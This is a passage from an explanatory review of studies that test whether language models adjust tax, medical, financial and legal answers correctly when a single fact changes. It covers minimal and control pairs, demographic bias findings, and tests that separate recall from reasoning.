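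The benefit also depends on someone having already translated the law for the model. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models translate both the law and the case for 35 of SARA's hardest tax-amount questions. GPT-5.1 got 44 percent right this way and 16 percent when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 22 percent right by translating and 41 percent by answering directly. The margins of error are around 15 points, but the results suggest that translation doesn't help all models when they have to translate the law themselves.

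### Removing a fact or contradicting it

Real taxpayers leave things out and contradict themselves. In *Solving Versus Verifying* (September 2026), Sadowski and Chudziak tested how six models handle such omissions and contradictions, using 91 of SARA's tax-amount cases. In 78 edited versions, they removed a number that the calculation needs, such as the amount of Alice's income, so that the case said only that she "had income." In another 108, they kept every fact and added a sentence that contradicted one of them. Alice and Bob might file separately in one sentence and jointly in another.

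The models could return a dollar amount, or "null" if the facts didn't determine the answer. In a separate run, each model received the same text and only had to classify it as missing a fact, containing two conflicting facts, or neither. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. An answer within 10 percent of the right amount for the unedited case counted as correct on that case, and as a repeat of the old answer on an edited one.

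| Model | Correct on unedited cases | Repeated old answer, number removed | Repeated old answer, contradiction added | Flagged the contradiction when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97 | 1 | 75 | 77 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93 | 1 | 63 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 0 | 76 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89 | 1 | 68 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 1 | 23 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 | 7 | 77 |

When a number was missing, the four most accurate models almost never gave the old answer. This is some evidence that they had not memorized SARA's tax amounts, since the remaining names, dates and other facts could still have triggered recall. Qwen3.7-Plus is the most informative example because it still answered most of these cases. It returned "null" for only 27 percent of them and often gave $0 instead, but it gave the old amount less than 1 percent of the time.

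With a contradiction added, the same four models gave the old answer 63 to 76 percent of the time and returned "null" at most 15 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini again answered $6,621 for a text in which Alice and Bob filed both jointly and separately, but it pointed out the conflict when asked to check the text.

The difference between solving and checking may come partly from the instructions, because the checking prompt listed a contradiction as one of three possible answers, while the solving prompt only mentioned that the facts might not be enough. Still, the models could find most of the contradictions when asked to check. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore discarded any answer for which the model's own check reported a contradiction. The four accurate models then declined to answer at least 77 percent of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on the unedited cases fell by at most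 about 5 points.

The check was much less useful for missing facts. The six models reported a missing fact in 80 percent of the *unedited* cases on average, often because SARA's cases don't mention details such as age, blindness or itemized deductions. A strict reader could reasonably ask for these details. The models found 95 to 97 percent of the conflicts about filing status but only 30 to 59 percent of those about dependents. Having a child doesn't strictly contradict having no dependents, because a child has to meet certain conditions to count as a dependent.

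Neither kind of edit measures adaptation, because neither replaces a fact with one that changes the correct answer. If a model stops giving $6,621 when Alice's income is missing, it evidently needed the income to produce that figure, but this doesn't show whether it would have calculated the right tax for a different income.

A contradiction is harder to interpret because a model that answers $6,621 may have missed the added sentence, or it may have detected the conflict and resolved it in favor of separate filing. The same model might adapt correctly if "jointly" replaced "separately" everywhere, but Sadowski and Chudziak didn't test such replacements. They also removed only numbers and contradicted only categories such as marital status, so the kind of fact could explain part of the difference between their two sets of results.

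### How much depends on reasoning before answering?

The four accurate models in that study all reason step by step by default before they answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not in the settings that Sadowski and Chudziak used, and they couldn't work through the tax brackets in their output because the prompt allowed only a single number. Since every model that reasoned was accurate and neither of the others was, the study can't show whether reasoning or general ability explains the difference.

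Other results suggest that reasoning greatly improves accuracy. In Jurayj and colleagues' test of exact tax amounts, DeepSeek-V3 got 22 percent right, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model but was trained to reason at length, got 74 percent. In two pairs of smaller models, scores rose from 9 to 43 percent in one pair and from 13 to 38 percent in the other.

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran it with a medium reasoning setting and asked for a brief explanation along with the figure, and it got 73 percent of the original tax amounts exactly right. Under Sadowski and Chudziak's conditions, it came within 10 percent of the right amount only 30 percent of the time. The studies used slightly different selections from SARA, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

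In a minimal-pair test that required a single number as the answer, GPT-5.2 would probably have seemed unable to adjust a tax bill to a new income. Most of its answers to both prompts in each pair would have been wrong, and so would the differences between them. The same model might have passed many of those pairs if it could have reasoned before answering.

But more reasoning doesn't always help. Asking GPT-3 to think step by step raised its score from 48 to 60 percent when the prompt included four worked examples, but lowered it from 71 to 65 percent when the prompt had none. Dou and colleagues also found that increasing newer models' reasoning effort did not consistently improve their results.

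### Newer models and consumer tax assistants

Complete tax returns are a harder test than SARA's short cases. In July 2025, Bock, Molisee and colleagues gave four models all the information for 51 fairly simple federal returns (*TaxCalcBench*). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every important line right in 32 percent of the returns. Its score rose to 52 percent when the researchers allowed each line to be off by up to $5. Most of these small errors came from using the bracket formula instead of the IRS tables. Other errors were more serious, such as misjudging who qualifies for the child tax credit.

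Much newer models do better, though on different returns. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 fictional taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result of the main tax form right in 82 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64 percent of returns, the highest share of any model tested. Its error rate on the medical expense deduction, which has the threshold that also caused errors in OpenTaxSolver, was about five times its average.

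TaxLab also tests missing facts more realistically. The model starts without some of the information and has to get it by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. A model that assumes a typical value instead of asking is likely to get the return wrong.

These tests measure accuracy, and a typical pair of TaxLab cases shares only about a fifth of its tax issues, so the cases can't serve as minimal pairs. However, TaxLab includes 3,142 executable tax rules, each tied to an official source, so a tester could create minimal pairs by changing one fact in a case and rerunning the rules to get the new return.

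Calculation may no longer be models' main weakness on tax questions that call for research or explanation. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers US corporate tax, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 78 percent, in September 2026, and the best score on calculations was 88 percent. The leading model on Vals AI's *TaxEval v2*, a more general set of tax questions, scored 80 percent that month.

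Tests of free and consumer products are smaller and more anecdotal. The Finance Buff, a personal finance blog, gave the free versions of four chatbots a 2026 case involving Social Security benefits, where the correct tax was about $1,640. ChatGPT answered $325. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test in which three people asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions. The chatbots got many factual questions right, but they made assumptions about who was asking, and their answers varied when the testers repeated a question. Both problems would interfere with a minimal-pair test of these products.

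In 2024, the Washington Post's technology columnist asked the assistants built into TurboTax and H&R Block where a daughter who goes to college in another state should file her taxes. According to The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of accountants, H&R Block's assistant answered that she has to file in both states. She has to file in the other state only if she earned income there. A tester could turn this question into a minimal pair by asking it about a student with a campus job and then about a student with no income in that state. An assistant that always recommends filing in both states would be right only about the first student.

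## Do models adapt medical and other advice when a fact changes?

Minimal-pair tests of medical advice tend to predict only the direction of a change, because medicine has no equivalent of the tax brackets for calculating its exact size. A doctor can say that a new test result rules out a particular drug, but usually can't say exactly how much a fast pulse should raise a patient's risk of death.

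### Cancer cases with one edited fact

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) tested six models on 224 cancer cases for which specialists had already agreed on treatments. Each case had a patient file, typically about 80,000 characters long. Before running the models, Turk defined 12 edits to these files and wrote down how each one should change the recommendations.

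Some edits changed a biomarker, a feature of the tumor that helps doctors choose a drug. If a breast cancer went from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, for example, the model had to stop recommending trastuzumab and other drugs that target the HER2 protein. Other edits added a treatment that had failed, deleted a biomarker from the file, or added or removed an operation. A language model compared the recommendations for the two versions and gave 1 point if they changed as predicted, 0.5 for a partial change or one that appeared only in the reasoning, and 0 for no change.

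| Edit | Number of edits | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed treatment added | 269 | 0.58 (GPT-5.4) | 0.87 (Grok 4.20) |
| Biomarker changed | 129 | 0.33 (GPT-5.4) | 0.52 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Biomarker deleted | 80 | 0.23 (Grok 4.20) | 0.41 (GPT-5) |
| Surgery added or removed | 306 | 0.04 (GPT-5.4) | 0.17 (Grok 4.20) |
| All edits, including five to the cancer's stage | 789 | 0.31 (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 (Grok 4.20) |

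The models adapted best to a failed treatment and worst to a change in surgery, even though the timing of other treatments depends on whether the patient has had an operation. Surgery edits make up 39 percent of all edits, so they lower the overall scores considerably. Without them, the six models would score between 0.48 and 0.66.

The surgery scores are also the least trustworthy. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 of the results, including 49 that involved surgery, and at least one reviewer flagged 29 of those 49 as medically incoherent. Some edits added curative surgery to the file of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A sensible model might ignore such an entry, and Turk's rules would give it a 0 for doing so. On the 20 surgery results that nobody flagged, the reviewers' scores still averaged 0 for five of the six models. Incoherence therefore probably doesn't fully explain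 the surgery scores, but 20 results is very few for six models.

When the software removed an operation, it deleted the entry for the procedure, but notes elsewhere in the file could still refer to the patient as "post-op." The rules, which no oncologist had vetted, also gave half credit for reasoning that acknowledged the change, but that is hard for a model given only the edited file.

The language model that did the scoring agreed with the majority of the reviewers on 69 of the 100 results. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 overall and only 0.16 for surgery. But the average surgery scores were nearly the same, at 0.10 from the language model and 0.09 from the reviewers, so the averages are more reliable than the score for any one case.

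Turk also measured how well each model's original recommendations matched the specialists' treatments. Grok 4.20 ranked last on this measure but first on adapting to edits, while GPT-5 ranked first on matching and fourth on adapting. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.49, but with only six models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong 36 percent of the time.

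Random variation in Grok's recommendations could also explain its results. Turk ran no control pairs, and a model whose recommendations vary a lot from run to run will sometimes drop the drug it should drop by chance. Such a model could miss many of the specialists' treatments and still score well on adapting.

In another experiment, on 100 of the surgery edits, the models had a tool for reading the file one section at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.27, and four other models also improved. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05, although it opened mostly the same sections as the others. Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 had the information but didn't act on it. The tool also cut each section off at 8 kilobytes, so the other models may have improved partly because they had less text to read at once.

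### Vital signs and proportionate adjustment

Shorter texts also made models more responsive in a study of intensive-care patients. *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2025) took 1,001 admission notes from a Boston hospital and changed one detail at a time, such as age, race or heart rate, to make 166,731 edited notes. Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, predicted whether each patient would die in the hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

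To predict the direction of each change, Tagliabue and colleagues rated vital signs from −2 (very low) to +2 (very high), with 0 as normal. If s is this rating, the change in severity is

Δs = |s after the edit| − |s before the edit|

For example, a heart rate of 89 beats per minute is normal and one of 120 is very high, so changing 89 to 120 gives a Δs of 2. The model should then predict a higher risk of death and a longer stay. Tagliabue and colleagues also looked for proportionate adjustment, where a larger change in severity changes the prediction more.

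The models received each patient's details in two forms, the full note and a short template listing only demographics and vital signs. The table shows the averages across the eight models for edits to vital signs.

| Measure | Full notes | Short templates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death moved in the right direction | 67% | 88% |
| Flip rate for predictions of death | 4% | 22% |
| Length of stay moved in the right direction | 65% | 81% |
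| Flip rate for length of stay | 3% | 29% |

A prediction that moved at random would go in the right direction about half the time, so the results for full notes are fairly weak. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution is reasonable, since a doctor who knows the patient's history would also put less weight on a single heart rate. Also, the rest of the note may still describe the patient's original condition.

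Across all patients, the average predicted risk nearly always rose with severity, though individual predictions were less orderly. The rise in the average is weak evidence that the changes were the right size. Microsoft's Phi-4 passed every check of this ordering on the full notes but reversed only 0.9 percent of its predictions of death. No formula gives the correct increase in risk for a heart rate of 120, so the study can check the order of the adjustments but not their exact size.

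The severity scale is also crude. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that it treats high and low values as equally serious. It counts a rise in systolic blood pressure from 115 to 125 as a deterioration, which is a doubtful prediction for a patient in intensive care.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B show why accuracy alone can mislead. With the templates, it correctly predicted whether a patient would die 93 percent of the time, more often than any other model. But only 7 percent of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would do equally well. GPT-OSS-120B flipped its prediction after only 1.6 percent of the edits. Its predictions of length of stay flipped 27 percent of the time, but they moved in the right direction only 51 percent of the time.

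Age had the largest effect of the demographic details, which makes sense for these predictions. Race and gender had smaller average effects, but changing one of them flipped as many as 23 percent of predictions in some comparisons. Most of the models predicted longer stays for Black patients. These predictions might reflect real differences in how long hospitals keep patients, but they don't justify recommending different care to patients with the same medical needs.

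### Does a patient's income change the recommended care?

Whether someone with chest pain needs a CT scan depends on their symptoms, not their salary. Two prompts that ask about medical need and differ only in income therefore form a control pair, and the model should give the same recommendation for both.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, on 500 invented emergency-room cases. Each case had 24 versions, one with no social label and 23 that labeled the patient by income, housing, race, gender identity or sexual orientation. For each version, the models answered four multiple-choice questions about how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to order a mental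 health assessment.

As a group, the nine models recommended more testing when the patient was labeled high-income and less when the patient was labeled low-income. The effects on individual models were modest. The high-income label raised the testing score by 7.4 percent for Qwen2-72B and 3.5 percent for Qwen2-7B. Some other labels had much larger effects. For example, GPT-4o was 73 percent more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was labeled homeless.

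These figures come from the October 2024 preprint. In April 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a larger version of the study, with 1,000 cases, 32 variants of each and more than 1.7 million answers. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models again recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients, and the main patterns held after a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction matters because even the preprint's 23 labels, nine models and four questions allow 828 comparisons.

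Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their preprint neither repeated the prompts nor tried other phrasings, so it can't show how much the models' answers change because of wording alone. Averaging over 500 cases smooths out much of the random variation that repeats would measure. The lack of rewordings is more serious, because every label adds words to the prompt and draws attention to a social detail. The published version compared the models' answers with physicians' answers as well as with the unlabeled cases, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). The comparison with physicians can show whether the models' advice is unusual, but not how much of the change comes from wording.

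One of the preprint's results suggests that merely mentioning a detail can change a model's advice. Omar and colleagues print five cases in which most of the models began recommending a mental health assessment after a label was added, although two physicians saw no medical reason for one. In four of the five, the label "heterosexual" also had this effect. One patient had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. The models may have treated any stated sexual orientation as relevant to the case.

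This explanation fits income less well, because the high and low labels moved testing in opposite directions. The words "high" and "low" might still lead a model to recommend more or less testing regardless of what they describe. A tester could check this with a control pair in which the patient lives on a high or a low floor.

*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also lacks a baseline for ordinary variation, because it doesn't report how similar two answers to the same prompt would be. Ghosh and colleagues changed only the patient's pronouns and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning across the versions. The average similarity was above 0.80, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning. They then examined the least similar pairs for signs of bias.

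The effect of income may also depend on the medical problem. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the low-income label raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 percentage points, the opposite of the pattern in the emergency-room study. The differences between labels shrank when the cases included clearer medical details. Models therefore don't always recommend fewer scans for poorer patients, though income shouldn't have affected the recommendations in either study.

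### When income is relevant

Some medical advice should take income into account. If two drugs work equally well and one costs far more, a doctor might recommend the cheaper one to a patient with little money. But Omar and colleagues asked what care the patient needed, not which of several adequate treatments to choose. A patient who can't afford a necessary scan still needs it, and a good adviser would recommend it and discuss ways to pay for it.

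Income is also a poor guide to what a patient will pay. A low-income patient with good insurance may pay nothing for a scan that costs thousands of dollars for a higher-income patient without insurance. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which covers three Chinese models, treats income and insurance as separate facts and reports that both affected the models' answers.

A tester can separate medical need from affordability by asking two questions about the same pair of patients. The answer to "Which scan does this patient need?" should be the same at both incomes. The answer to "Which of these two equally effective drugs should I choose?" may differ, especially if the prompt gives the prices and the patient's insurance coverage. If a lower income changes the scan but not the drug, the model is applying income to medical need instead of affordability.

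### Investment advice that depends mostly on one answer

Income should usually matter in investment advice. US rules require advisers to consider a client's finances as well as their willingness to take risks. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family recommend investments for 1,000 invented clients. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details. For the share invested in stocks, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88 percent of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55 percent with GPT-5.4, while income had little influence.

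The clients differed in many ways at once, so these are not minimal pairs. Each detail's weight also depends partly on how much it varied among the invented clients. The study therefore can't show how much a given client's advice would change with a higher income, but it suggests which fact to test.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used profiles of 800 real US households that had answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. In the full survey panel, 41 percent of households chose a different answer the second time. The study gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each profile with the 2007 answer and, separately, with the 2009 answer, keeping all other facts at their 2007 values.

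For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Running the same prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Bakshi and colleagues also repeated the test with three other prompt wordings, and the average effect of the risk answer changed by at most 2.5 points. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on a particular phrasing, though it isn't quite a paraphrase baseline.

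They also tested each of 100 households with every possible answer on a risk scale from 0 to 10. Each one-point increase raised the recommended share of stocks by 5 to 8 percentage points on average. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the households, whatever their age or wealth.

The models clearly respond to this fact, and in the right direction. Whether they respond by the right amount is harder to say, because people's answers are unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from the theory of psychological testing to estimate a client's true attitude:

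t = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer, and m is the answer that the client's age, income and other facts would predict. The correlation ρ between the 2007 and 2009 answers is 0.47, and the facts explain 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21). This makes λ about 0.33. If the facts predict a 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33, so an adviser should respond to only a third of the difference.

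By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. The estimate assumes that nearly all the changes in people's answers were noise, but the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two surveys, and some people had probably changed their minds. It also assumes that the models normally take the answer at face value. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the face-value response by telling the models that the answer was very reliable. If the true reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard, and the other six models' advice would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far.

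Irrelevant facts can affect investment advice too. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice. They then added a label such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of stock funds when the label was male. Labels for race made almost no difference. The gender label explained only about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote, which a minimal pair holds constant.

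### Failing to adapt and adapting to the wrong fact

Tests need both minimal pairs and control pairs, because a model could otherwise score well by changing its advice after every edit or by never changing it. Legal researchers have started to use both. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, list facts that should affect a criminal verdict, such as whether the defendant acted in self-defense, and facts that should not, such as the defendant's wealth. They report that existing models react to irrelevant facts and often confuse similar offenses. One of their measures is too generous, because it counts any change in the verdict when an edit should change it. A switch from theft to fraud would count even if the new facts called for an acquittal.

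Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, one version supports the charge, and the other changes a decisive condition so that the charge no longer holds. Models sometimes returned a guilty verdict for both. Making a model less inclined to convict would fix some of these errors, but the model could also then acquit when the evidence supports the charge. Wang and colleagues therefore score the two versions together.

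The two faults also do different kinds of harm. When a model fails to adapt to a biomarker, a patient may get a drug that can't work for that tumor, but a specialist who knows the case can spot the mistake. Adapting to income can be harder to spot because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. A poorer patient told to have a basic blood test can't see that a richer patient with the same symptoms would have been sent for a scan.

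Making models react less to unreliable answers can also make them react less to real changes. Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that people's answers about risk are unreliable. In a test where the client's answer always changed by one level, the warning cut the average change in advice from 33.5 to 17.8 percentage points. It had the same effect when the client had really changed their mind, because the model could not distinguish the two cases. In the main test, the warning also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk.

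Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted exchange, the adviser asked about the new answer, and the client said either that it was a mistake or that it was deliberate. When the client said it was a mistake, the advice differed by only 1.9 points from what the client would have received without the mistake. When the client said it was deliberate, the advice changed slightly more than it had when the adviser didn't ask.

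## Which simpler rules could produce the same answers?

Suppose a model gives a single person's 2026 tax as $4,552 on a taxable income of $40,000 and $7,912 on $60,000. Both answers are correct, so the model passes the minimal pair. It may have applied the tax brackets, but at least four simpler rules produce the same two figures.

The model might recall the answers, since worked examples often use round incomes. It might link a keyword to an answer, for instance by giving $7,912 whenever the prompt contains "$60,000" and $4,552 otherwise. It might take the dollar figure nearest to the question and calculate the tax on that, whatever the figure refers to. Or it might use a rough formula that fits only the incomes in the test. The flat 12 percent rule fails this pair, but a straight line through the two correct answers passes it:

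tax = 0.168 × income − $2,168

At $50,000 this formula gives $6,232 instead of the correct $5,752, and at $10,000 it gives a tax of minus $488.

### A crossed design for the tax question

The tester can tell these rules apart with a crossed design, which pairs each income with every presentation. Two incomes and five presentations make ten prompts, each asking for the person's federal income tax for 2026.

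The plain version states only the taxable income. Another version gives 2,000 hours of work at $20 or $30 an hour and says all the pay is taxable. Two versions add, just before the question, a dollar amount that the model should ignore. The first adds the person's taxable income for 2025, which is $60,000 for the person who had $40,000 in 2026 and $40,000 for the person who had $60,000. The second adds a $25,000 gift from the person's parents, on which the person owes no income tax. The last version keeps the income the same but changes the law, telling the model to suppose that the 22 percent rate is 25 percent.

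Each cell in the table gives the answer for the lower income and then for the higher one.

| Presentation | Correct use of income | Recall | Keyword | Nearest figure | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 |
| Wage and hours | $4,552, $7,912 | Unclear | $4,552, $4,552 | $2, $3 | $4,552, $7,912 |
| 2025 income added | $4,552, $7,912 | Unclear | $7,912, $7,912 | $7,912, $4,552 | $4,552, $7,912 |
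| Gift added | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 | $2,752, $2,752 | $4,552, $7,912 |
| 25 percent rate | $4,552, $8,200 | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $7,912 | $4,552, $8,200 | $4,552, $7,912 |

All five columns give the same answers for the plain pair, but any two of them differ on at least one other pair. Including a 2025 income is especially useful because both prompts then contain the same two amounts, and only the year shows which one to tax. Under the nearest-figure rule, the tax falls when the 2026 income rises. The tester could give the extra income to a spouse instead, as long as the prompt says that the couple files separately.

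An income of $40,000 is a control for the new rate. None of it falls in the 22 percent bracket, so the tax should stay at $4,552. The straight line gets every row right except the one with the new rate. Testing a few more incomes, such as $50,000, would also expose the error.

Recall's predictions are the hardest to specify because they depend on which stored question the prompt resembles. If the training data included an example with an hourly wage, the model might get that row right as well.

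Some rows also require extra work, so a model could fail the wage version by multiplying wrongly. To check for this, the tester should ask in a separate conversation, "What was my taxable income in 2026?" If the model answers that correctly but gets the tax wrong, the problem isn't in finding the income.

An even simpler rule for yes-or-no questions is to favor one answer. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small edits to conversations, such as changing "he didn't" to "he did," and asked yes-or-no questions about them. On their hand-edited set, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered 96 percent of the questions whose answer was "no" and 11 percent of those whose answer was "yes." GPT-3.5 got 71 percent of the original conversations right and 71 percent of the edited ones, but got every version of a conversation right only 43 percent of the time.

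One remedy is to ask for something that is hard to guess. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that when models are asked whether a logical formula has a solution, they can score deceptively well by saying "yes" too often, so it also requires them to produce the solution. For the tax question, the tester could ask for the amount of tax in each bracket.

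### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

If a model only recalls answers, it should fail as soon as the numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this with 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math questions. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. In a separate set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 5 of the 25 models.

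| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 77 |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy only slightly, so these models can't have been relying mainly on stored answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless took the drops as a sign that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

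The evidence that models rely on patterns learned in training is weaker than it looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant drop in accuracy in only 8. The new versions of the problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the paper found a significant drop in 4 models. Microsoft's Phi-2 stopped losing accuracy when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it probably struggled with calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the paper found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

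They didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average." Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. In another, the prompt gives today's prices for some school supplies and mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90, although the supplies cost $291 now. This is the same kind of error as taxing the 2025 income.

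The irrelevant clauses in CORE-100 hardly affected newer models. But a model is less likely to mistakenly use the color of a couch's cover than a number it could subtract, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### A new rule for a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the same kind of task but changed the rule. One of their 11 tasks was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes after 8. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89.

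The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got every sum right in base 10 but only 23 percent in base 9. When told to think step by step, it got 98 percent right in base 10 and 39 percent in base 9. To check that it understood base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it which number follows a given one in that base, and it was right 90 percent of the time. It therefore mostly understood base 9 but often couldn't add in it.

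Familiarity mattered more than closeness to the usual rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 (82 percent), which is common in computing, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10.

A low score on a changed rule can underestimate a model's ability. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 39 to 88 percent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changed tasks may be harder than the originals and others may be easier than they look. For example, if a logic problem replaces "dogs" with "headphones," a model could swap the word back and recall the original. They conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

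The closest recent equivalent to changing the number system is the version of SARA with new numbers in the law, where GPT-5's score on exact tax amounts barely fell. But changing a number in a tax law departs less from the familiar rule than changing the number system does.

### Familiar problems with one detail changed

A model can memorize both methods and answers, and a memorized method still works when only the numbers change. A test can detect this only if the edit makes that method fail.

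*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. Simple edits changed the answer but not the method, and hard edits changed a few words so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94 percent on the originals, 95 percent after simple edits and 78 percent after hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 92, 91 and 78 percent.

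The hard edits often made the problems more difficult, so the drop doesn't measure recall alone. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of the wrong answers and attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. These figures are rough because the sample was so small.

One of the original problems picks three of ten people at a round table and asks for the probability that they sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each sit beside the second. The answer becomes 1/36 because the second presenter must sit in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. It was right in ten of 20 attempts, so a single attempt could have made it look either competent or dependent on recall. Huang and colleagues attributed three of its ten errors to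 memorization.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found much larger drops on much easier problems. Their annotators collected well-known Chinese puzzles and changed a phrase in each. In one, two cars start 300 kilometers apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Across 158 text puzzles, o1's score fell from 86 to 30 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 86 to 23 percent.

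The models may have mistaken the changed phrase for a typing error and answered the usual puzzle. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problem contained no mistakes and should be taken literally. Scores on the altered puzzles rose to 41 percent for o1 and 26 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so this explains only part of the drop.

The size of the drop partly reflects the choice of puzzles. The researchers picked originals that leading models could already solve, and 32 of the altered text puzzles have no solution, which makes them a different kind of task. The tested models also date from early 2025 or before. The best of the newer models in CORE-100 did about as well as people on pairs like the car wash question, which is a similar trap.

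### Medical cases built to trigger a habitual diagnosis

Psychologists use the term "Einstellung effect" for sticking with a familiar solution when the problem has changed. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect with 5,383 pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a patient's description of their symptoms. The second keeps most of that description but replaces the details that distinguish the correct diagnosis from its closest competitor, so that the competitor becomes correct.

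A model that diagnoses from the general picture of a case should repeat its first diagnosis when one fact changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured how often models did this in pairs where they got the first case right. This "bias trap rate" was 52 percent for GPT-5 and 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the remaining answers were wrong. The rate at which a model adapted is the share of pairs where it got both cases right, divided by the share where it got the first case right. The table gives percentages of the pairs where the first diagnosis was right.

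| Model | Changed to the correct diagnosis | Repeated the old diagnosis | Changed to another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
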